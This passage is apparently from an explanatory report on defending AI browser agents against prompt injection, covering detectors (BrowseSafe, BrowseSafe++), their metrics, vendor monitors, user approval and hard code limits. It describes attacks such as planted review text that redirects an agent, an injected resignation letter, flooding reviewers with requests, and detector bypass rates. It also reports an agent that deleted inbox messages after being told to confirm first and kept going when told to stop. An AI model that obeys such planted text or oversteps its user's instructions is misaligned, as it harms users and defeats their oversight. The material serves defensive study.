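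OpenAI has since introduced Computer History, which keeps a timeline of what the user does on a Mac, in apps as well as on websites, so that they can later ask ChatGPT to find, say, the planning document they were working on yesterday. It is off by default, requires ChatGPT's memory feature, and lets users choose which apps and sites to include, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

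Computer History replaced a research preview, described in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, that made memories from screen captures. It uses interaction events and text from macOS accessibility features. It keeps no screenshots or audio and never includes private browsing, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. The raw event files stay on the Mac for 48 hours. OpenAI's servers process these files to write the summaries, and the company says the servers don't keep the files afterwards.

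These limits mostly reduce what OpenAI holds. The summaries remain on the Mac as unencrypted text files until the user deletes them, and other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them. An attacker who gets malware onto the computer might therefore learn about months of work without fooling ChatGPT. The head of Malwarebytes' consumer security unit warned that malware could use the files to see how someone spends their workday.

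OpenAI also warns that the feature increases the risk of prompt injection, because ChatGPT can later read content from a malicious website the user visited. If the feature records the site, visiting it may be enough to expose the user, even if they never ask ChatGPT about it.

The training setting has the same gap here as in Atlas. According to TweakTown, OpenAI says it doesn't train on the memory files, but it may train on conversations in which ChatGPT uses them if the user's settings allow it. The record can also include other people's information. OpenAI tells users to pause collection during sensitive communications unless the people involved have agreed to it, but those people have no setting of their own.

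## How does software spot a malicious page while the agent reads it?

The settings described so far limit which accounts the agent can reach and which stored notes it can reveal, but none of them stops it from reading the malicious hotel review. A detector examines the page itself, and the browser's software uses the result to decide whether the agent may use the page.

Spotting a malicious page is difficult because ordinary pages are also full of instructions, such as "Enter your dates" and "Call reception if you arrive after ten." The detector has to distinguish these from text meant to redirect the agent, and do so quickly on every page.

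### From page to verdict

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers mark every tool that can bring outside content to the agent, including those that read emails, calendar events and uploaded files. Whenever the agent uses a marked tool, the software sends a copy of the raw result to its detector. It removes any summary written by another model, because the summary might leave out the planted instructions or have been influenced by them.

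The detector can receive the page as HTML (its underlying code), Markdown (a plain text format that keeps headings and links), an accessibility tree or a screenshot. Ideally it gets the same version as the agent, because converting a page can remove or change text. The detector BrowseSafe processes only text, so it can't detect instructions inside an image.

If a page is too long to score at once, the software splits it into chunks. BrowseSafe flags the whole page if it flags any chunk, so a hundred harmless reviews can't outweigh a malicious one. But longer pages are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each chunk independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 20-chunk page would have a chance of 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 per cent.

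The detector gives each page a score, and the software flags pages that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless pages that are flagged. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of harmless pages. They suggest that a system that recovers smoothly from false alarms could accept 5 or even 10 per cent and catch considerably more attacks. They also propose sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model. Even if that model clears the page, the software can still use the borderline score to make a later check on the agent's actions stricter.

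The software can then block the page, warn the agent about it or let the agent continue. BrowseSafe blocks the page and gives the agent a short notice in its place. Without the notice, the agent might mistake the block for a loading failure and keep trying. The notice leaves out the malicious text, partly so that the attack can't succeed while the agent explains it to the user.

### Scanning before the agent reads, or while it reads

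The simplest approach is to scan each page before the agent reads it. The agent never reads a page that the detector flags. But every scan adds a delay, and a complex task can involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls. When Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a detector, it took 23 to 36 seconds a page. At 23 seconds each, scanning 50 pages would add about 19 minutes.

BrowseSafe scans the page while the agent's model reads it and plans the next step. If planning takes three seconds and the scan takes half a second, the user loses no time. This is safe only if the software holds the planned step until the scan result arrives, since the agent could otherwise send an email before the scan finishes. If the scan flags the page, the software has to cancel the step and also remove the page from the model's context, because the model has already read the planted instructions.

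### BrowseSafe and the trouble with F1

Perplexity and Purdue University published the BrowseSafe study in November 2025. They built 14,719 test pages and added distractors, harmless elements that resembled attacks, to both malicious and harmless ones. In early experiments without distractors, detectors had memorised words common in attacks. The more than 20 models in the study averaged about 90 per cent accuracy on pages without distractors and about 81 per cent on pages with three, weighting malicious and harmless pages equally.

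The study ranks detectors by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of malicious pages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are malicious. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A high F1 requires both high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few missed attacks). BrowseSafe had a precision of 97.8 per cent and a recall of 84.1 per cent, for an F1 of 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best F1 was 86.3 per cent, and PromptGuard-2, a much smaller detector that can run without a graphics processor, reached 36 per cent.

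The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* misread an F1 score as a detection rate when it reported that PromptGuard-2 detects 35 per cent of attacks. The 35 per cent is the F1 of the smaller version, which caught only about 21 per cent of attacks. The article also gave BrowseSafe a "detection rate" of 91 per cent and concluded that nearly 10 per cent of attacks got through. The 91 per cent is closest to BrowseSafe's balanced accuracy, which also counts how often it correctly clears harmless pages. Based on its recall, the share of attacks detected, BrowseSafe missed about 16 per cent of the attacks in Perplexity's own test.

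BrowseSafe performed well on websites it hadn't seen in training, but its F1 score fell to 78.8 per cent when attackers placed instructions in kinds of location missing from its training data. Researchers at the security company Lasso also reported a bypass rate of 36 per cent within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*.

### BrowseSafe++ and its paired pages

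The BrowseSafe attacks were synthetic. In October 2026, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a much larger set of attacks from the live web. Its benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages. Of these, 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, and the other 6,488 reuse injections from BrowseSafe. Nearly all the researchers list Perplexity as an affiliation, so the company helped write the benchmark on which its own detector ranks first.

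The researchers began with about 1.15 million pages that Perplexity's existing classifier or a set of 25 text patterns had flagged as suspicious. After removing duplicates, they had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judge every page twice, and kept a page only if at least four of the six votes were that it contained an injection. This left 58,036 pages, or 5.3 per cent. They then rewrote the page around each injection, replacing names, brands and other identifying details to protect privacy, but left the injection itself unchanged.

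This selection probably makes the test easier than the live web. The collection excludes attacks that both the classifier and the text patterns missed, and attacks that most of the voting models misclassified, so the benchmark can't measure how many such attacks a detector would miss.

Each pair consists of an attacked page and a copy without the injection. Both have the same topic, layout and request to call reception, so a detector can't use these to tell them apart. If researchers collected the two groups separately, the attacked pages might come mostly from forums and the clean ones from news sites, and a detector could score well by learning to recognise forums.

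Chen and colleagues used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which is two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots. In training, each detector has to classify both pages correctly and also give the attacked page a clearly higher score than its clean copy. Training minimises this quantity:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's score, which is higher when an attack seems more likely. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty for wrong classifications that grows when the detector is confidently wrong. The last term compares the two pages' scores. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows steadily when z is above it. This term therefore shrinks as the attacked page's score rises further above the clean copy's,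 past the margin m. The weight λ sets how much the comparison counts. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

Suppose the attacked hotel page scores 2.0 and its clean copy scores 1.8. The lead is 0.2, so the softplus term is about 0.85. If training lowers the clean copy's score to −2.0, the lead grows to 4.0 and the term falls to about 0.03.

During training, the text detector gets only the part of the page around the injection and the matching part of the clean copy. In use, nobody knows where an injection might be, so the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the page the highest of those scores.

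### How well the detectors did

Chen and colleagues tested the text detector and 16 other models on the remaining 9,175 pairs, so half of the test pages contained an attack. This table gives results for BrowseSafe-Guard and five of the other models, with F1 scored from 0 to 100 and the false-positive rate (FPR) in per cent.

| Detector | HTML F1 | HTML FPR | Markdown F1 | Markdown FPR | Tree F1 | Tree FPR |
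|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35 | 93.26 | 7.40 | 92.98 | 5.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32 | 91.30 | 15.10 | 91.55 | 13.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99 | 88.96 | 21.21 | 89.67 | 19.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71 | 90.07 | 19.18 | 90.74 | 17.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32 | 89.54 | 20.98 | 87.44 | 27.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03 | 84.89 | 3.77 | 84.44 | 4.84 |

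OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score of the general models, but it flagged about one in seven harmless pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. The published figures imply that on HTML it caught about 80 per cent of attacks, compared with about 97 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 98 per cent for BrowseSafe-Guard.

BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. It scans an HTML page in about a fifth of a second.

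The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, however, because it had trained on pages from the same collection. The general models had only a written prompt, and most had to answer yes or no, so the researchers couldn't adjust a threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier study that most of the models they tested would match or beat their detector if trained on the same data. The result is good evidence that specialised training helps, but weaker evidence that BrowseSafe-Guard would keep its lead on attacks unlike those in the collection. Such attacks are likely, because combinations of attack type, placement and goal that the researchers hadn't seen before appeared in every quarter of 2026.

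BrowseSafe-Guard's lead also depends on whether it reads the page as Markdown or HTML. Its false-positive rate is more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML. A stricter threshold cut the Markdown rate to 0.88 per cent, but F1 fell to 90.58. That works out to the detector catching about 84 per cent of the attacks instead of 94 per cent.

Some models catch different attacks depending on which view of the page they read, even though the researchers checked that each injection appeared in every view. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, caught 73.70 per cent of attacks in its best single view and 87.68 per cent when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. Checking every view would also produce more false alarms, and GPT-OSS already flagged 15 to 35 per cent of harmless pages in a single view.

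On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard's second detector reached an F1 of 93.32 with a false-positive rate of 6.08 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of four general models tested on the same images, reached 78.70. GPT-5.4 nano scored 78.43 on its best text view but only 37.53 on screenshots. A good score on text is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will protect an agent that works from screenshots.

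### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks make up half of the pages in the test, but they are surely much rarer in everyday browsing. This difference greatly affects precision but hardly affects recall or the false-positive rate, which are each measured on only one kind of page.

If one page in 1,000 contained an attack, 100,000 pages would include 100 malicious ones and 99,900 harmless ones. At the rates it achieved on HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch about 98 of the attacks but also flag about 1,350 harmless pages, or 1.35 per cent of them. Only 98 of its roughly 1,450 flags, about one in 15, would be correct, compared with nearly 99 per cent in the test.

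On the same assumption, about one flag in 50 from Claude Opus 5.5 would be real, and about one in 150 from GPT-6 Astra. The general formula, where p is the share of pages that contain an attack, is:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

The proportion of BrowseSafe-Guard's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common malicious pages are. If one page in 100 were malicious, about 42 per cent of the flags would be correct. If one in 10,000 were, only about one flag in 140 would be. *BrowseSafe++* doesn't show which share is closer to reality, because it counts the suspicious pages that Perplexity collected, not all the pages that the agent read. The false-positive rate could also differ in practice, because the clean test pages are copies of pages that had attracted an attack, and a typical page may be easier to recognise as safe.

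The benchmark's construction provides a rough check on the calculation. Perplexity's existing classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the collected pages. Even if all 58,036 confirmed pages came from that group, the voting models confirmed only about one in ten of the flagged pages. Some of the rejected pages may have been real attacks, and Perplexity may have set the classifier to flag generously. Still, the low share suggests that false alarms are also a problem in practice.

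The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds. If it blocks the page, the agent loses information it may need. Chen and colleagues measured the effect by using BrowseSafe-Guard to screen Markdown pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector flagged 6.93 per cent of clean pages, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85 to 91.21 per cent. Blocking can also be easily exploited. A competitor who posts an obvious injection in a hotel's reviews could stop agents from reading about the hotel at all.

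Warning users instead would keep the page available, but they would see 14 false warnings for every real one, which would cause the same problem that led Brave to avoid repeated prompts.

### Models that follow attacks they can recognise

Chen and colleagues tested whether a separate detector is needed when a large model can identify an injection if asked. They gave 15 models the same attacked pages twice. In one run, the model only had to say whether the page contained an attack. In the other, it worked as an agent on a user's task while reading the page, and GPT-5.4 judged whether it had followed the planted instructions.

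The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those (74.15 per cent), the same model had flagged the page in the separate test, so failure to recognise the attack can't explain most of the cases.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, compared with 15.83 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.97 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, missed the attack and then followed it on 18.95 per cent of pages.

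The 74 per cent figure needs care because a model that flagged every page would have flagged all the injections it followed without recognising any of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 came fairly close, flagging 68.66 per cent of clean Markdown pages. The agents were also instructed not to pause for confirmation, and the judge counted even partial compliance as following an injection, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had requested. Following an injection in this test was therefore often far less serious than sending an attacker the user's files.

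The study doesn't establish why a model that can recognize an attack may still fall for it. One plausible reason is that the detection prompt makes the model look for attacks, while the task prompt gives it a job and presents the page as material for it. Whatever the cause, the agent's ability to spot an attack is a poor substitute for a separate check whose result the software can enforce.

### Monitors in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

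OpenAI has used such a check since it released Operator, its browser agent, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test with 31 injection scenarios that had worked on earlier versions of the model. The final model was still susceptible in 23 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent without any protections. OpenAI reviewed these cases by hand and considered only one truly concerning. Its prompt injection monitor caught that one, but a single case can't establish a detection rate.

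OpenAI explained that in a later version of Operator, the monitor examined the current screenshot and paused the agent if it found suspicious activity. For the agent that followed in July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions multiple monitors and filters that the company can update quickly when it learns of new attacks. The card gives test results for the model's trained resistance to injections but none for the monitors. When Atlas launched that October, Stuckey said in the post Willison quoted that OpenAI had added new systems to detect and block attacks.

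Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes one classifier that checks the content reaching the agent and another that checks each proposed action before it runs. The second can block an action or pause it for the user's approval. Chrome has its own check on proposed actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that when the content check finds a likely attack, the software warns Claude to treat the page with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. A false alarm is therefore less disruptive than it would be if the software blocked the page. But the model still reads the malicious text and has to recognize that it shouldn't follow it.

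Anthropic's results suggest that how well this approach works depends heavily on the attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Of the attacks the model encountered, 8.0 per cent succeeded against the model alone, 7.6 per cent with the extension's original safeguards, and 1.4 per cent with improved classifiers and better handling of their warnings.

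Anthropic later tried stronger attacks from professional testers. Against the same model, these succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 16.7 per cent with the November ones. The safeguards had cut the success rate by more than four-fifths in the first test but by only about a twentieth in the second. Anthropic had also changed the model's settings and the grading between the tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably reflects the attacks more than the grading.

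Anthropic has since trained its detectors on more types of attack and added the check on actions. With both in place, none of the stronger attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Only 3.8 per cent succeeded against Opus 5 without any safeguards, so much of the improvement came from the model itself. The content detector's share of the remaining improvement is unclear, since the check on actions may have stopped attacks that the detector missed.

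## Does it help to make the user watch and approve?

Detectors miss some attacks, and a model may follow planted instructions even if it can identify them as an attack when asked. The user can still prevent the harm if the agent must ask for approval before it sends an email or spends money. But the user has to check the request carefully, and they handed over the task so they could stop thinking about it.

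### When the agent stops for the user

Atlas had Watch Mode for sensitive sites. In the October 2025 post that Willison quotes, Stuckey said the mode warned users that a site was sensitive and required them to keep its tab active. If they switched to another tab, the agent paused, so someone who started a task on their bank's site and then read the news in another tab would have returned to an unfinished task. However, a tab can be active without anyone looking at it.

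Willison tried the agent on GitHub and an online banking site shortly after launch. Neither seemed to trigger Watch Mode, and the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application. He compared Watch Mode to a driver-assisted car that requires hands on the wheel, and wanted to see it work before counting it as meaningful protection. A test of two sites can't show how often the trigger failed, and OpenAI may have changed it later. But a user who saw no warning couldn't tell whether OpenAI considered the site harmless or the feature had failed. OpenAI described Watch Mode for Atlas, and Atlas's successors may not have it.

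Answering a confirmation request takes less attention than watching the agent work. OpenAI says its agents should ask before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email, and the agent waits if the user is away.

Some products hand control back to the user at a login or payment page, and the task stalls if nobody responds. Once the user types the password or card number, the agent continues. Having the user type the password can keep it away from the model, though the agent can still use the logged-in session.

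An alert about a blocked action is different because the software has already stopped the action, so the user can safely ignore the alert. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the model first looks for a safer way to continue after a block. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval.

The products differ in when they stop for the user. This table lists triggers that their makers or the press have described, and a product may have others.

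| Product | When it stops for the user |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Before a new website, by default; at login pages |
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Before a new website; before each use of browsing history |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Before a new website; when a classifier flags an action |
| Chrome auto browse | Before certain sensitive actions |
| Copilot Cowork in Edge for Business | At logins and payments, where the user takes over |

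Asking users to approve websites stops different attacks than asking them to approve actions. If planted text tells the agent to take data to the attacker's own site, asking the user to approve that site gives them a chance to refuse. But if the user has already allowed the agent to use their email, only asking them to approve the message itself would stop the agent from emailing the data out.

### What approval needs in order to stop an attack

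In one OpenAI demonstration, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI's written account doesn't mention a confirmation request, although OpenAI gives sending an email as an example of an action that should prompt one.

To prevent an unwanted resignation letter, an agent would have to ask the user before sending it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 paper on the progress and limits of agents, points out that asking only after an irreversible action notifies the user but gives them no control. If the model decides when to ask, planted text that gets it to resign for the user might also get it to treat the resignation as already approved. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm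 before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Ordinary code can hold every outgoing email until the user approves it, regardless of what the model outputs. But the code has to detect every way of taking the action. For example, a rule triggered by a shop's checkout button could miss a purchase completed through a second assistant.

The request would also have had to show the email's recipient and text. "Send this email?" wouldn't have been enough, because the user was expecting the agent to write an out-of-office reply. Approving a plan in advance wouldn't have helped much either, since "read recent messages and write an out-of-office reply" sounds harmless.

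A summary written by the deceived model can be misleading too, because it may describe the letter as the reply the user wanted. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to use harmless-looking summaries this way, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It's safer for the software to copy the recipient and text directly from the outgoing message.

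Finally, the user would have had to read the request and see that it was wrong. That is easy with a resignation letter, but much harder if planted text in a review has led the agent to choose a worse hotel. The confirmation request would show a real hotel, the right dates and the correct price, but not the better hotels the agent had rejected.

The attack may continue even if the user refuses to approve an action, because the malicious email is still in the mailbox and the agent may read it again. The user also needs a way to stop the task and cut off the agent's access.

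Approval stops a harmful action only if all of these conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a request appears before 95 per cent of harmful actions and shows the real consequence in 90 per cent of those cases, and the user then refuses half the time. Approval would stop 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 43 per cent, of the harmful actions. Software that always asked and always showed the real consequence would raise that only to 50 per cent, so the protection depends heavily on how often users refuse.

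### What people do with repeated requests

The largest study of user approval comes from Claude Code, a coding agent rather than a browser. Until 2026 it asked by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent by August 2026. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

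A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who judged every request correctly would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. To measure attention, testers have to include a request that the user should refuse.

Anthropic tested user approval with 1,053 paid participants, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Participants caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

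Anthropic used the result to argue for making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The fall over the session fits fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the people who reached 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start.

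Many users also avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them.

People describe their own behaviour more favourably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1 per cent of those surveyed said they paid close attention to permissions. The study's interviewees tended to oversee an agent less as they grew more confident in it, which may help explain the gap. Someone could read every request in the first week and hardly any by the third month, and still consider themselves careful.

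### What people notice when they supervise an agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to Watch Mode. Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. The test websites contained dark patterns (designs that manipulate people, such as pre-ticked boxes) but no prompt injections. Participants watched recordings of Operator and could pause them. Letting the recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

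According to the study's text, supervision improved avoidance in 14 of 16 tasks, but the published rates improved for only ten of the 16 designs, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The share of people who avoided harmful default settings rose from 33.3 per cent when they worked alone to 80 per cent when they supervised. For information hidden in places people rarely check, it rose from 20 to 33.3 per cent, so two-thirds of supervisors still missed it. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about nine percentage points.

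Some of the improvement may have come from Operator itself, which the researchers had chosen because it avoided more dark patterns than the other agents they tested. Supervisors also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, often without noticing the manipulation. That would stop many injections too, but it would leave the task unfinished.

Watching the agent also made people notice less of the page. Participants reported seeing no dark pattern in 66 per cent of cases when they supervised the agent, compared with 59 per cent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. One said that the agent had clicked on an item and "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess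 why the agent had made a choice.

Participants paid more attention to explicit requests, and almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for instance before it placed an order. This is encouraging, but the sessions lasted only about an hour, probably too short to show whether this would last through months of daily requests.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on the live web, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved the user in planning, but these strategies helped less with stopping such an action once it had become visible. This suggests that it may be easier to prevent problematic actions than to rely on someone to notice and stop them. It is less certain that this applies to prompt injection, because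 the user approves the plan before the agent reads the malicious page. The plan can help only if something keeps the agent to it afterwards.

A successful injection may also give the user little reason to look closely. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with coding agents, found that participants often decided whether to check further based on whether the result appeared to work. Visible failures could prompt them to start actively checking again. But if an agent secretly sends the user's data elsewhere and still delivers a good hotel comparison, the user sees no failure.

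### Fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions

Yan tested whether asking users for approval less often would help. In the test, which involved no attacker, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group had to approve every action. They allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary actions but also 40.3 per cent of the unnecessary ones (96 of 238), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Of the 34 people in this group, 12 let the assistant read private messages and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People in this group spent about 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each.

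For a second group, a language model allowed eight routine actions and left ten for the user to decide on, including all seven unnecessary ones. These participants saw far fewer requests, but they approved 46.1 per cent of the unnecessary actions.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, setting each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 unnecessary actions (66.8 per cent). Their rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but more unnecessary actions went ahead than in either of the other groups. Participants in all three groups still reported a high level of control.

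The unnecessary actions often looked helpful. For example, nearly everyone who had to approve each action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. A request to forward tax documents to a stranger should be easier to refuse. The participants also risked no money or data of their own. Even so, the study is evidence that showing people fewer requests is not enough to ensure they make good decisions.

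In Yan's study, the group asked to approve every action still refused about 60 per cent of the unnecessary ones, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants only had to supervise and saw each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers were in the middle of coding. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but everyday use of an AI browser is probably closer to Anthropic's study, since people delegate a task so they can do something else.

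### Is it fair to leave this to the user?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission and they could interrupt it or take over the browser. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that such promises can turn users into "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Their argument draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where even specialists struggle to check agents' work.

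When Atlas launched, Willison similarly complained that its main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*). If users had to do that, there would be little point in delegating the task. Better agents may make the problem worse. Passi and Singh warn that people become complacent when a system almost always works.

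Attackers can also exploit approval requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a human reviewer who gets tired, concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe. It warns of flooding attacks, in which an attacker triggers enough requests to wear the reviewer out. If the decline in Anthropic's study reflects fatigue, 50 harmless requests before the dangerous one could cut the chance of a refusal from about one in six to one in 20.

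Defenders of confirmation requests can reply that products don't need to ask about everything. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the action, with a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact ones. Passi and Singh also want deliberate interruptions at well-chosen points, but with developers and the organisations that deploy agents sharing the responsibility.

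In Anthropic's logs, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they engage more with plans. But a user may reject a plan because it is a poor way to write the program, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

Anthropic has chosen to rely less on the user. In October 2026 it announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The software allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky, and Claude then looks for another route. This avoids approval fatigue, but in an earlier test the software missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than the user authorised. Anthropic said it wasn't a substitute for careful human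 review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Asking the user to approve an action makes the most sense when the action is rare, hard to undo and easy to judge from the request alone. A bank transfer to a new recipient meets all three conditions if the software shows the name and the amount. A choice between two hotels is harder to judge, because the user would have to repeat the research to know whether the agent had chosen well.

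## Which limits hold even when the model is deceived?

A hard limit still works when the model is deceived, because ordinary code enforces it. If the browser can't open the user's bank site, planted instructions to transfer money from it will fail even if they fool the model and nobody is watching. A confirmation request protects the user only if it appears at the right moment and the user reads it.

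### Asking the model and restricting it

A company that doesn't want its agent to email files to outsiders could have its mail software reject any message from the agent that has an attachment and an outside recipient. The software checks each message against a fixed condition, so no wording from the model can change the result. The company could instead put the rule in the agent's instructions. The model would probably follow it, but would read it as text alongside the user's request and anything a stranger has planted in a page.

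Only the second approach can give a guarantee, and that guarantee covers only what the rule forbids. If the rule blocks attachments, the agent could still paste the file's contents into the message or send a link to it. A bug in the mail software could also let an attachment through.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, drew the same distinction at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media reports that he called "soft" guardrails, which tell a model what not to do, mostly useless because a smart model will find a way around them. He recommended "hard" boundaries in code. "Mostly useless" seems too harsh a description of relying on the model, since Claude Opus 5, without any safeguards around it, resisted all but 3.8 per cent of Anthropic's stronger attacks. But an attacker who can keep trying may still get through.

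OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company's software caps the refunds. If the cap is £50 per customer, even a very convincing lie costs the company at most £50. OpenAI wants agents to have similar limits, so that an attacker who deceives the model can do only so much damage.

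### How Chrome restricts its agent

Seven weeks before Google launched auto browse, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described how the browser would restrict its agent. The design uses both code and additional models, and the two are easy to confuse.

Parker gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The planner, a Gemini model that reads the pages and chooses each action, proposes sites to use. A gating function then decides which of them are relevant to the task and classes each relevant site as read-only or read-writable. The agent can read pages on read-only sites, such as the recipe site. On read-writable sites, such as the supermarket, it can also click and type. Chrome doesn't send the model anything from other sites, including advertisements that a page embeds from elsewhere.

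Suppose a comment under the recipe contains instructions to copy the user's bank statements into a public forum. The deceived planner requests the bank's site. The gating function doesn't receive the comment, so the attacker's text can't influence it directly. If the function classifies the bank's site as unrelated to the recipe, Chrome doesn't open it.

Before the planner can navigate to a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, itself a model, decides whether to add the site to the list. Chrome's code then enforces the list, even if the model was wrong to approve the forum.

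The User Alignment Critic mainly checks whether each action the planner proposes serves the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the raw page. If it rejects the action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

The critic should easily reject a gift card that the planner tries to add while shopping for the recipe. It would be less likely to reject an overpriced brand of olive oil, because the action looks reasonable and the critic doesn't see the page that lists cheaper brands. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner. The critic also isn't completely isolated, because the action metadata it receives comes from a planner that may have been deceived.

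Several other checks apply at particular moments. This table shows what makes the decision in each case.

| Question | What decides |
|---|---|
| Is a new site relevant to the task? | A model |
| Is the agent trying to use a site outside its permitted set? | Code |
| Does an action serve the user's goal? | A model |
| Is an address the model wrote already a known, public one? | Code |
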